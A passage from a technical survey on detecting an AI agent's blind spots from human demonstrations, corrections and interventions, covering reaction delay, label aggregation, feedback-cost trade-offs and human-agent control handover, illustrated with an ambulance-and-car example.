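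Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger, but the mechanism for calling the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. An agent with a blind spot cannot rely on its own perception to decide this, and its blind-spot predictor is not ready until the feedback has been collected.

One round of labelling could also serve several agents. The Pong Blocker took both the screen and the action as input, and it stopped every catastrophe for agents with different designs, including one trained to seek catastrophes. A blind-spot predictor receives only an observation, so a new policy requires a new predictor. But if engineers store the judged action with each label, they can reuse the labels wherever the new policy chooses the same action.

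### When the person reacts late

The simulated oracle in Catcher and Flappy Bird stops the agent at the exact step where its action becomes unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that people cannot do this, and leave the problem to future work.

Suppose the car chooses ten actions per second and the supervisor reacts one second late. The car should have pulled over when the ambulance was close behind, but by the time the supervisor takes control, the ambulance has swerved around it and the road behind is empty. The observation "large white vehicle close behind" then receives ten 0s, and "empty road" receives the 1. Because a single 1 from corrections is enough to flag an observation, the agent would flag every empty road and might miss the real blind spot.

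Demonstrations have a milder form of this problem. A driver who hears a siren takes a moment to react and meanwhile keeps driving, just as the agent would. Those steps count as matches, and the mismatch appears only when the driver starts to pull over.

One way to correct for delay is to divide the blame for a stop among the steps before it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a formula that gives each step a share equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it. Researchers often assume that all delays up to the average human reaction time are equally likely. If that time is 0.8 seconds and the agent acts every 0.1 seconds, eight steps each receive one eighth of the blame. Seven of them may not have caused the stop, and if the person took longer than 0.8 seconds to react, the step that did cause it receives no blame.

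Another method treats every state in a short window before the stop as bad. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) explain in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that this works poorly when delays are long, because a window long enough to include the original error also includes more safe states.

Zhu and colleagues propose learning from many runs which steps to blame for an intervention. After each intervention, the person estimates how much error they tolerated before stepping in, which is more if they were distracted. A stretch of driving that led to an intervention must have had a total cost above that tolerance, so it must have cost more than a stretch that led to no intervention under the same or a lower tolerance. From many such pairs, a model learns a cost for each state and action. Steps that are common in both kinds of stretch should receive little blame. In simulated driving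 and humanoid tasks, they report fewer crashes without a loss of performance.

This approach would need to change before it could label blind spots. Driving on in front of a large white vehicle appears in many stretches without a stop and in only a few with one, so its learned cost would be low, just as averaging penalties hides a rare hazard. It would be safer to use the learned cost only to find the most suspicious step before each stop, then give that step a full label of 1.

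A person could also replay the last few seconds before each stop and mark where the agent's action became unacceptable. Since stops are much rarer than steps, this shouldn't take long. But a reviewer who knows the run ended badly may blame an early action that was still harmless.

### What people do when they supervise

Zhu and colleagues observed delays in their sessions with human experts. Sometimes an expert failed to react in time, or saw the agent drifting and waited to see if it would recover. In some cases the expert took control too late to prevent a crash.

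People often seem to wait before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The 24 recorded runs contained about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot for roughly 40,000 of those steps. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and estimated each action's value. The robot's actions were hardly worse when people intervened than at other times. The moments when they intervened differed from others in the lack of progress over the preceding steps.

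This is a problem for experiments with a simulated oracle. The one in Catcher flags an action as soon as it loses too much value, which is close to the simulated supervisor that Teegavarapu and colleagues found unrealistic. They built another that intervenes mainly when progress stalls, and used it to rank six learning algorithms by final success. Its ranking matched the one from real users exactly, while the ranking from a supervisor that reacted to individual bad actions matched less closely. But people may react faster when a mistake could do harm, as when a car ignores an ambulance, than when a simulated robot fails to grasp something.

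The same study found that corrective actions were further from the best action than the actions in human demonstrations were. This matters a lot if an agent learns to copy corrections. It matters less for learning blind spots, because the label doesn't include the replacement action, and the timing of the stop is more important.

Demonstrations take effort that a count of labels leaves out. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people failed at least five times on average for every ten successful demonstrations, and many complained about the joystick. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) tested three interfaces with 12 students. The students needed less practice to move the robot's arm by hand than to control it remotely, but they preferred remote control for collecting large amounts of data.

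The interface also has a large effect on how tiring a demonstration is. *DexDirect* (2026) measured this with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Moving the arm by hand had an average workload score of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. Moving it by hand took more physical work, but people reported much less mental demand and frustration.

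These scores compare ways of demonstrating with one another, so they cannot show whether demonstrating is easier than supervising. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study of corrective demonstrations, found a generally low workload when people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee, but they were under no time pressure, which is a large part of what makes supervising a car hard. To test the original assumption, researchers would have to have the same people demonstrate a task for an hour and supervise an agent on it for another, then compare their workload and the resulting predictors.

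### Choosing feedback by information per unit of cost

An agent can also choose what to ask for as it learns. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, let a robot choose between demonstrations, corrections, a preference between two runs, and a yes-or-no judgement of one run. (A correction here means that the person improves a whole run that the robot proposes, rather than stopping it midway.) The robot starts with many possible reward functions and estimates how much each kind of answer would reduce its uncertainty about the right one. This is the information gain. It then chooses the question with the highest value of

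information gain / log(cost).

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs themselves, at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no answer. Their formula divides information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration has four times the cost of a yes-or-no answer but a divisor only 1.9 times as large. If a demonstration provided 2.4 units of information and a yes-or-no answer 0.9 (both invented figures), the demonstration would score higher, at 0.80 to 0.56. Dividing by the cost itself would reverse the choice, with 0.12 for the demonstration and 0.18 for the answer. When costs have been measured in minutes, it is therefore better to divide by the minutes themselves.

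When all questions cost the same, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences. With the different costs, it asked more yes-or-no questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) similarly found that demonstrations provided a lot of information at first and then little more, while comparisons provided information less efficiently but more of it in the end. Both results come from learning a reward function. A tenth demonstration of the same road may also add little when learning blind spots, but to choose its questions this way, the agent would need to measure its uncertainty about which observations are blind spots.

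Anand and Saisubramanian also consider whether the person will answer at all. Their robot scores each feedback format f by

ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε)),

where ψ is the probability of getting an answer in that format and C its cost. V measures how far the robot's learned model still differs from the feedback after learning from that format, so a small V raises the score. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received: t is the current round, n the number of times the person has answered in that format, and ε a small number that prevents division by zero.

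In simulations, corrections prevented side effects with less feedback than the other formats, but the researchers list the need for constant human guidance as a limitation. Comparing the robot's actions with demonstrations required less guidance but worked less well. The best order for using the two formats depended on the task. When the robot had to push a box, starting with demonstrations and then using corrections led to lower penalties on a small feedback budget. When the robot could not avoid breaking vases, it was better to start with corrections.

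The robot is given the costs and answer probabilities in advance, and the simulated feedback is immediate and accurate. Real people get tired, which can change which type of feedback is best to request during a session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when a person chooses very well, but comparisons are better when the person is less reliable. An agent that began with demonstrations might therefore benefit from switching to easier questions after an hour.

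### Ten hours of one person's time

Suppose a company can pay one driver for ten hours and must choose between reviewed demonstrations and corrections. The figures here are invented. The car meets 12 large white vehicles per hour, and 2% of them are ambulances. With demonstrations, the driver spends eight hours on the road and two on the review. With corrections, the driver spends six hours supervising the car and four on breaks and safety preparation.

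A careful driver pulls over early, so the review produces an "unacceptable" label for only 40% of ambulances. The supervisor sees the agent's own mistakes and stops it in time for 80% of ambulances, so the label goes to the right observation, but stops it late for the other 20%.

| | Reviewed demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the road | 8 | 6 |
| Large white vehicles | 96 | 72 |
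| Chance of a correct unacceptable label per vehicle | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Chance of at least one such label | 54% | 69% |

Corrections do better here despite the shorter time on the road. They would lose this advantage if the supervisor could watch for only four of the ten hours. The share of ambulances hardly affects the comparison, because it changes both options in the same proportion, but it determines whether ten hours are enough. The company would need about 26 hours with corrections, or 39 with reviewed demonstrations, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct "unacceptable" label.

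Corrections therefore save 13 hours, but in those 26 hours the company should expect about 0.74 late stops with an ambulance behind the car. That is about 17.5 hours of work saved per late stop. If preventing one late stop is worth more than that, reviewed demonstrations are the better choice. A company testing a box-pushing robot might accept the late stops, but they would be hard to justify for a car that blocks ambulances.

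## Separating the agent's blind spots from the human's mistakes

The driver in the ten-hour example sometimes stops the car too late but always knows what the car should have done. Real drivers also settle for second-best actions, make slips and overlook things. Any of these can make the person's action differ from the agent's. If the agent attributes every difference to a flaw in its own perception, it will ask for help from a person who may be the one making the mistake.

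Even rare human mistakes can create false blind spots. When the oracle judges the agent's own action, the label aggregation treats a single objection as proof of a blind spot, because it assumes that the oracle never rejects an acceptable action. If a supervisor wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable actions, a safe observation with 100 labels has a 63% chance of receiving at least one objection and being recorded as a certain blind spot. *GAINS* (2026), a method for training robots with human help, attributes people's inconsistent interventions in similar situations to reaction delay, fatigue and subjective judgement. If the algorithm assumed a small positive error rate instead of zero, it could discount isolated objections, but it would then need more than one objection to identify a real blind spot.

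### Demonstrators who choose any acceptable action

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested an imperfect demonstrator in Catcher. In each state, the simulated demonstrator picked at random among the actions the oracle would accept, instead of taking the best one. It played less well than before but never took an unacceptable action.

With few labels, this made the labels worse, as one might expect when the demonstrator differs from the agent more often everywhere. But with 50,000 labels, the Dawid-Skene step classified 92.9% of observations correctly, compared with 47.7% for optimal demonstrations, and the AUC of the resulting predictor rose from 0.6 to 0.96.

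The improvement comes from the safe observations. With an optimal demonstrator, they form two groups with different mismatch rates, which misled the algorithm. A demonstrator who picks at random differs from the agent on the left half of the screen too. All safe observations then have similar mismatch rates, and the blind spots stand out because their rates are higher.

For example, suppose all three paddle movements are acceptable at a safe observation, and the demonstrator picks the agent's movement a third of the time. Then 67% of labels are mismatches. At a blind spot, suppose half of the fruit is bad. When the fruit is bad, the agent's movement is unacceptable and the demonstrator never picks it, so every label is a mismatch. When the fruit is good, 67% of labels are mismatches, so the overall rate is 83%. It takes many labels to tell 67% from 83%. With ten labels, a cut-off of at least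 eight mismatches catches 78% of blind spots but also flags 30% of safe observations. With a hundred labels, a cut-off of at least 76 catches about 98% of blind spots and flags about 3% of safe observations.

Despite the better labels, the agent played much worse. In the trial run, its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, and it asked for help at 15% of steps instead of 29%. The Dawid-Skene step had underestimated the share of blind spots, which made the predictor's threshold too high. More labels made this worse, because the estimated share fell as the algorithm became more certain.

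An algorithm can classify most observations correctly and still badly misestimate the share that are blind spots. If 150 of 1,000 observations are blind spots and the algorithm misses 70 of them but makes no other mistakes, it is right 93% of the time but estimates the share at 8% instead of 15%. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues supplied the true share for both imperfect and optimal demonstrations, the agent that had learned from the imperfect ones earned much more reward.

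Nobody knows the true share in practice, so the proposed method collects both optimal and imperfect demonstrations. The agent uses 33% of its labels for optimal demonstrations, which serve only to estimate the share. It uses the other 67% for imperfect demonstrations, which it uses to aggregate the labels and train the classifier. In Catcher, this led to a much higher reward than using imperfect demonstrations alone.

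This remedy replaces an underestimate with an overestimate. The share estimated from optimal demonstrations is too high, so the threshold ends up low and the agent asks often. This is usually the safer error, but the method does not limit its size. Anyone using the remedy in another task should check that the agent does not ask almost all the time.

Real people are also unlikely to choose at random among acceptable actions. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned, even though both usually succeeded. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot learned to grasp it from the right. Someone with such a habit would differ from the agent 100% of the time in some safe situations. That is higher than the 83% mismatch rate at the blind spots in the example, so the algorithm would label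 those safe situations as blind spots. The rise to 92.9% therefore depends on the demonstrator varying their choices among acceptable actions.

The test also leaves out real mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that people teaching a robot may press the wrong joystick button or take a longer path than necessary. Its method adjusts the demonstrated actions towards a simple, consistent explanation of what the person was trying to do. This is useful for imitation but risky for finding blind spots. Suppose a car cannot tell an ambulance from other large white vehicles, and a driver pulls over for the one in a thousand that is an ambulance. The method would treat that action as an exception to a simple pattern and might remove the only evidence of the danger.

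### An agent that has not mastered the simulator

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also shortened the agent's training, so that its policy was imperfect even in the simulator. The table shows all four combinations in Catcher with 50,000 labels. "Labels correct" is the share of observations that the Dawid-Skene step classified correctly.

| Demonstrator | Simulator policy | Labels correct | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Steps asked |
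|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 47.7% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable action | Optimal | 92.9% | 0.63 | 0.40 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 38.8% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable action | Imperfect | 94.4% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 17.7 | 9% |

With an optimal demonstrator and a poorly trained agent, many safe observations receive only mismatch labels, because the agent always takes its second-best action there and the demonstrator never does. The Dawid-Skene step separates these observations from the rest and classifies them as blind spots. It therefore overestimates the share of blind spots, and the agent asks for help at half of all steps, which gives it the highest reward in the table.

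Part of that reward does not come from the predictor. A poorly trained agent is worse at moving under fruit, which is an advantage when the fruit is bad. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent with the imperfect policy scores higher even if it never asks, which they attribute to the game's design.

According to the paper's abstract, relaxing both assumptions improved performance, and according to a later section, it worked better than relaxing either one alone. The table supports the later claim only for the labels, where 94.4% is the highest figure. The F1 scores with both imperfections are higher than with neither, but lower than with an imperfect demonstrator alone. The reward with both is 17.7, far below the 44.9 for two optimal policies and the 53.9 for an imperfect simulator policy alone, and it fell as the number of labels grew.

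The paper's explanation doesn't fit the table either. The paper attributes the improvement to the agent estimating a larger share of blind spots and therefore asking much more often. But with both imperfections, the agent asked at only 9% of steps, the lowest of the four figures.

The claim can still hold when the penalty for asking questions is large. If C is again the total penalty for asking at every step of a run, the agent with both imperfections scores 17.7 − 0.09C, and the agent with neither scores 44.9 − 0.288C. The agent with both scores higher once C exceeds about 137 points, roughly three times the reward the other agent earns in a run before the penalty.

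### Two partners who overlook different things

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) also drops the assumption that a demonstrator, even one who picks second-best actions, notices everything that matters. The person in its model has blind spots and also makes random errors, so the problem is to decide at each step whether the agent or the person should act.

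They also change the agent, which can now sense the relevant feature but has learned to ignore it. The car may have a detector that responds to ambulances, but no ambulance appeared in the simulator, so the detector's output never affected the reward and the policy doesn't use it.

This paper defines blind spots over real states instead of observations. A real state is in the agent's blind spot if the agent's action there is worse than the best action by more than a tolerance ε. This loss, ΔQ, is calculated as for the simulated oracle. The same test applied to the person's action defines the person's blind spots. The term covers only systematic errors that cluster in some part of the world, not occasional slips.

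The agent's training and the person's demonstrations cover different parts of the real world. The agent was trained in a simulator that has cars and trucks but no ambulances. The person gives demonstrations only where she is comfortable driving, on roads with ambulances but no large trucks. The agent will encounter both ambulances and large trucks on real roads. Before it drives there, it has plenty of simulator data, including the value of each action, and a limited number of demonstrations without rewards.

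### Finding the features the person uses

The agent first fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict the person's action from everything the agent can sense. This produces an approximate copy of her policy, which the agent needs later. The features with non-zero weights are the ones she seems to use.

This step removes distractors, which are features that differ between the simulator and the road but don't affect driving. If all trees are green in the simulator and red in the real world, an outlier detector would flag every real road. The imitation model can ignore the colour of the trees because the person's actions don't depend on it.

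Some of the remaining features duplicate information the agent already uses. Suppose the agent measures the distance to the car in front with a proximity sensor, while the imitation model uses a camera that detects cars. If the agent treated the camera signal as a feature it had missed, it would flag a possible blind spot whenever there was a car in front.

To remove such duplicates, the agent combines its own features with the person's and measures how accurately the full set predicts her actions. It then tries leaving out, one at a time, each feature that only she uses. If the best of these smaller sets predicts no worse than the full set, the agent drops the feature that was left out and repeats the process, choosing at random between ties. It stops when any further removal would lower the accuracy. The remaining features that only she uses are the missing features, which help explain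 her actions but which the agent has learned to ignore.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that removing features one at a time can fail when several matter only in combination, although their experiments kept enough of these features. Features that matter only for rare hazards are also hard to identify. If ambulances appear in 1% of demonstrated steps, leaving out the ambulance feature lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which a small set of demonstrations may not reveal.

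### Deciding whose mistake it was

The agent can now label both partners' mistakes without anyone judging them directly.

| Source of the state | What the agent finds | Whom it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The person's predicted action is worth much less than the agent's | The person |
| Simulator | The person's predicted action is about as good | Nobody |
| Demonstration | Both choose the same action | Nobody |
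| Demonstration | They differ, and a missing feature is present | The agent |
| Demonstration | They differ, and no missing feature is present | The person |

In the simulator, the agent's policy is optimal by assumption, so any serious difference between it and the person's policy must be the person's mistake. The person never drives in the simulator, but the agent can use its copy of her policy to predict what she would do. Suppose a truck is ahead, changing lanes is worth 50 points, and the copy stays in the lane, which is worth 10. If the tolerance is 20, the loss of 40 points exceeds it, and this state counts as one of the person's blind spots.

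In the demonstrations, either the human or the agent may be wrong. If an ambulance is present and the driver pulls over where the agent would have driven on, the difference probably comes from the feature that the agent ignores, so it counts as evidence of a blind spot in the agent. If the driver brakes on an empty road where the agent would have driven on, no missing feature can explain the difference, so the agent treats the braking as a random human error.

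Random errors need a label even though they are not blind spots. Suppose the person errs at 20% of steps on ordinary roads, where the agent drives perfectly. If the labels ignored these errors, the person and the agent would appear equally safe there and would get control about equally often. If the labels include them, the person gets a higher risk score on ordinary roads, so the agent drives.

The rule for demonstrations depends heavily on the list of features. The car in the original ambulance example has no feature for ambulances, so whenever the driver pulled over for one, the rule would find no missing feature and record her correct action as a mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that performance depends on how closely the available features correlate with the errors. If a detector recognises only 30% of ambulances, for example, the agent can learn to hand over control for those,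 but the rule would still record the driver's correct response to the other 70% as a mistake.

A difference that no feature explains may come from a limitation of the agent rather than a mistake by the person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates how well any of the objectives it can represent would explain the person's input, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from it. An agent looking for blind spots could use a similar check. Scattered differences that it cannot explain suggest slips by the person, but if they keep occurring at the same kind of place, the agent may lack a feature.

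The method for finding the person's blind spots can also mislabel her, because it predicts her behavior near trucks from demonstrations that contain none. The imitation model has no examples of her reacting to trucks, so it will probably predict that she ignores them. A driver with twenty years' experience of trucks who met none during the demonstrations would get the same label as one who cannot handle them. A few demonstrations with trucks, or asking her, would show which kind of driver she is.

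### Estimating how common each blind spot is

The agent has far more simulator data than demonstrations, and the person's blind spots appear only in the simulator data. Training on the pooled data would lead the agent to attribute most of the mistakes to the person. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimate what share of the real world each kind of blind spot covers.

Let αₕ be the share of real states in the person's blind spots, αₐ the share in the agent's, and αₙ the share in which both can act safely. They assume that the simulator contains only safe states and the person's blind spots, that the demonstrations contain only safe states and the agent's blind spots, and that the proportions within each are realistic. Let x be the share of simulator states labeled as the person's blind spots, and y the share of demonstrated states labeled as the agent's. Then:

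x = αₕ / (αₕ + αₙ)

y = αₐ / (αₐ + αₙ)

αₐ + αₕ + αₙ = 1

Suppose x is 20% and y is 30%. The first equation gives αₕ = (0.2/0.8) αₙ = 0.25 αₙ, and the second gives αₐ = (0.3/0.7) αₙ ≈ 0.43 αₙ. The three shares add up to 1, so 1.68 αₙ = 1 and αₙ is about 0.60. The real world then consists of about 15% human blind spots, 26% agent blind spots and 60% states in which either can act (the total is 101% because of rounding).

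The estimates depend on where the person drives. If she demonstrates near a hospital and y rises to 60%, the estimated share of agent blind spots increases from 26% to 55% and the share of human blind spots falls to 9%, even though neither she nor the agent has changed.

The equations exclude joint blind spots, states in which both the agent and the human would act badly, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues say their method does not handle them. A real road may have a truck ahead and an ambulance behind, but the simulator has no ambulances and the demonstrations include no trucks, so neither source can show how often the two occur together.

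### Handing over control

The agent resamples its labeled data to match the estimated shares and trains two random forests. One estimates the probability pₐ that a state is in the agent's blind spot, and the other estimates the probability pₕ that it is in the person's. The agent acts if pₐ is no higher than pₕ, and the person acts otherwise.

The rule only compares the two partners' scores. If pₐ is 0.8 and pₕ is 0.9, the agent acts, although both scores indicate danger. Slowing down or stopping until the situation changes would be safer in a joint blind spot, but would require a threshold on the lower of the two scores.

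Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. In their new version of Catcher, fruit varies in colour and size. The agent trains with red and blue fruit of equal size and learns to ignore size, while the person sees only blue fruit, large and small. In the real version, the agent fails on large blue fruit and the person on small red fruit. Twenty texture features are added as distractors. The second task is driving on a three-lane highway, where the agent has blind spots near ambulances and the person near trucks. Its distractors are 20 features of the trees.

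They compared the method with the agent alone, the person alone and a benchmark for the best possible hand-over. To create the benchmark, they trained a program in the real version to learn from the rewards which partner should act in each state. In both tasks, the method earned almost as much reward as the benchmark and much more than either partner alone. It also left the agent in control more often than the benchmark did.

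Without feature selection, the advantage disappeared. The simulator had green trees, while the demonstrations and the real version had red ones. An agent that kept all its features associated red trees with its own blind spots. Every state in the real version contained red trees, so the agent always gave the person control and earned only what the person would have earned alone.

The method was also fairly robust to random human errors. As the person made more of them in the driving task, the method's reward fell but stayed above the benchmark's. The benchmark had learned to hand over to a person who made no random errors, so it handed over too often to one who did.

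No real people took part. A program trained in the limited demonstration world played the person's role, so it had exactly the blind spots that the method looks for. It had never encountered trucks, so predictions of its behavior near them were bound to be more accurate than they might be for an experienced driver. The two partners' blind spots also never overlapped. The near-optimal results therefore show that the steps work together when all the assumptions hold. Researchers on related problems have used more realistic data. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) presents a method for learning whether an algorithm or a person should make a decision, and evaluates it partly on records of real human choices.

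This method keeps both policies fixed, and the agent learns only who should act. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to design the machine's policy when a person decides whether to hand over to the machine and each perceives features the other does not. The paper proves that a team with the best machine partner can perform arbitrarily better than a team with the machine that performs best alone.

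An invented example shows why. A car chooses a speed, and the penalty is the square of its error. Half the time there is an ambulance behind, which only the driver can perceive, and the right speed is 0. Otherwise the right speed is 40 on a rough surface and 60 on a smooth one. Only the car can sense the surface, and the two kinds are equally common. A car designed to do best alone drives at 20 on rough surfaces and 30 on smooth ones. When there is no ambulance, its average penalty is 650, while a driver who always picks 50 has a penalty of 100, so she never hands over control. A car that ignores ambulances and drives at 40 or 60 has an average penalty of 1,300 alone, twice that of the first car. But with the driver it incurs no penalty, because she handles the ambulances and lets the car drive the rest of the time.

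This is another reason to keep an agent's simulator policy once a person reliably handles its blind spots. The general design problem is much harder than the example. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best partner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but they give efficient methods for several broad classes of cases.

### Inferring what somebody cannot perceive

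The 2019 rule attributes each difference to one partner but does not explain why a person makes mistakes. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Generative Error Model to infer the causes. An observer who knows the true state and the best policy watches an actor, which can be a person, a robot or a trained agent. The observer infers from the actor's behavior which features the actor cannot perceive and how often it errs for other reasons. For example, a driver who keeps missing cars beside her may need a warning light, while one who sees them but reacts carelessly needs training or reminders.

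The data consist of records, each with a real state, the actor's action and whether that action was an error. The model describes how such a record comes about:

1. A mask b assigns each feature a 1 if the actor cannot perceive it and a 0 if it can. The mask stays the same in all states.
2. The actor receives an observation o, which is the real state without the masked features.
3. The actor fills the gaps with assumptions. This gives an implicit state s, the world as the actor takes it to be.
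4. With probability 1 − η, the actor takes the best action for the implicit state. With probability η, it takes a random action. The number η is the execution noise.
5. The action is an error if it is unacceptable in the real state.

The observer then works backwards with Bayes' rule. For a set of records D, the probability of a mask and a noise level is

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π\*(aᵢ | s, η).

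∝ means "proportional to". P(b) and P(η) are the probabilities before seeing any data, and π\* is the probability of the recorded action aᵢ, given an implicit state and a noise level. The formula sums over the implicit states the actor might have assumed, then multiplies the results for all the records. It omits the error records because an observer who knows which actions are acceptable can work out the errors from the states and actions.

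The pattern of errors shows whether they come from a blind spot or from random mistakes. For example, an agent that should approach green objects and avoid red ones might approach all ten green objects and nine of the ten red ones. One explanation is that it cannot perceive colour, treats every object as green, and acts at random 10% of the time. With two possible actions, half of the random ones match this explanation by chance, so each action matches with probability 0.95. The probability of the whole record is then 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.019. Another explanation is that the agent perceives colour but acts at random 40% of the time. Each action is then correct with probability 0.8, and the probability of the record is 0.8¹¹ × 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.00000004. The record is therefore about 430,000 times more probable if the agent is colour-blind. If the agent had instead made two mistakes with each colour,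 noise would be by far the better explanation.

When there are few possible states, the observer can calculate the formula exactly. For larger tasks, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. They alternately draw a mask that fits the current noise level and a noise level that fits the current mask, then count how often each combination comes up.

### A colour-blind agent and a confusing kitchen

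The test used a ten-by-ten grid with one green or red object. The trained agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not perceive colour and treated every object as green. It also took random actions 10% of the time. With 100 records, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct mask, which hides only colour.

The model's most likely value for the noise was 40%, the highest it allowed, although the true value was 10%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that high noise makes many different actions plausible, so it fits the data more easily. They recommend better prior information about noise.

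Even a poor estimate of the noise can keep random errors from being mistaken for blind spots. When the agent took random actions 30% of the time, a version of the model with noise fixed at 1% attributed many of those actions to additional blind spots. The full model recovered the correct mask.

In the second test, real people prepared dishes in a mock kitchen. They had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes, then made 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute look at the menu after every five. The recipes called for both salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. This created a known blind spot, while the time pressure and the memory task led to many other mistakes. The experiment produced 2,420 records. About 24% of actions were errors, 7% from confusing salt and sugar and 17% from other causes.

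The kitchen had 14 ingredient locations, and the model allowed up to three of them to be hidden from the person. That leaves 470 possible masks, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. Analysing one participant at a time, the model found the exact mask about 30% of the time, so it was usually wrong about at least one location. With noise fixed at 1%, it did very poorly. With noise fixed at 20%, close to the true level, it did only slightly better than when it estimated the noise itself.

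The model can also estimate what people believed. In the place where the salt stood, people most likely assumed there was sugar. This is more useful than knowing only that the location was a blind spot, because it suggests labeling the two containers to fix the problem.

### What the model needs

The Generative Error Model needs an observer who knows every relevant feature and the best action in every state, whereas the methods for finding an agent's blind spots need only someone who can perform the task or recognise an unacceptable action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of an AI pilot that trains in a simulator with a limited view while a human observes everything. On a real road, nobody can list all the hazards in advance, and the model cannot identify a feature that is missing from its list.

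Some records also fit several explanations. Heavy noise can hide a blind spot, and when there are few records, a run of random errors can look like a blind spot. The noise term covers carelessness, lack of practice and misunderstanding of the task, but the model treats all of these as random. It has no separate category for systematic mistakes unrelated to perception, such as a cook always forgetting the same ingredient in the same dish.

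The fixed mask is also a simplification. A driver's view of the next lane depends on where the other car is, and dim light may make a feature hard to see without hiding it completely. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest masks that depend on the state or take values between 0 and 1. They also describe a version that learns directly how the actor responds to its observations, without assuming that it guesses what it cannot observe. That version would suit a person who knows that she cannot distinguish two colours, but it requires estimating many more quantities.

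Although the model cannot identify unknown hazards, it could help a company choose the people who look for them. The company could test its supervisors in a driving simulator where engineers know the right action at every moment. If a supervisor consistently overlooks motorcycles, someone else should judge the agent near motorcycles. The test could also measure how often each supervisor objects to an acceptable action, which would give the label aggregation a realistic error rate to use instead of zero. To measure this, the test would need to have people supervise rather than drive, since someone who rarely makes mistakes at the wheel may still misjudge another driver.

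## Predicting human interventions on robots and other deployed agents

In the blind-spot experiments, an observation was usually a few numbers, the predictor was a random forest, and a program acted as the judge. Many robots, by contrast, use cameras and neural network policies, and the judge is a person holding a remote control. The general idea of learning from disagreement with a person still works.

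The label aggregation is harder to apply to robots, because the Dawid-Skene step needs several labels for the same observation and a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice. Robotics researchers therefore usually train a network directly on individual labels, and its output approaches the share of positive labels among similar images. That share is high where the robot often goes wrong but close to zero for a rare danger that looks like something safe, so these networks are poorly suited to finding such blind spots.

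### Disagreement, takeover and failure

Researchers have trained such networks to predict three different things, none of which is quite the same as a blind spot.

| What the network predicts | Why a blind spot may get no positive label | Why a safe observation may get one |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's action will differ from an expert's | The comparison leaves out the part of the action that matters | Several actions are acceptable |
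| A person will take over | The person overlooks the danger, or waits to see if the robot recovers | The person is cautious or impatient, or prefers another way of doing the task |
| The robot will fail at its task | The robot completes the task but does harm on the way | The robot acts acceptably and has bad luck |

Disagreement, takeover and failure rates can differ widely. In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 large white vehicles, 10 of them ambulances. Its supervisor would have steered or braked noticeably differently at 200 of the 1,000, mostly because she leaves more room. She takes over 25 times, for 8 of the ambulances and for 17 ordinary vans that came closer than she liked. Every trip reaches its destination. For "large white vehicle", a network would learn a disagreement rate of 20%, a takeover rate of 2.5% and a failure rate of 0%. The two ambulances she overlooked would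 count as evidence that the car was right to drive on.

Under written rules, supervisors may take over early in some situations and wait in others. In *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), supervisors took over a walking robot when it came too close to people, whether or not it would have touched them. When it left the sidewalk, they took over only if it did not recover by itself. Labels based on these takeovers would mark some harmless approaches as errors and some real departures from the sidewalk as acceptable.

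People may also replace an action with one that is no better. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight supervisors, estimated the value of each action, and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A takeover is therefore weaker evidence of an unacceptable action than an objection from the simulated oracle, which never rejects an acceptable one.

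### Predicting disagreement with a driving program

An early method for predicting when an agent will disagree with an expert comes from imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy the expert instead of maximising a reward. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a neural network to drive in a racing simulator using images from a front-facing camera. The expert was a rule-based program with exact information about the road and the other cars. Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's.

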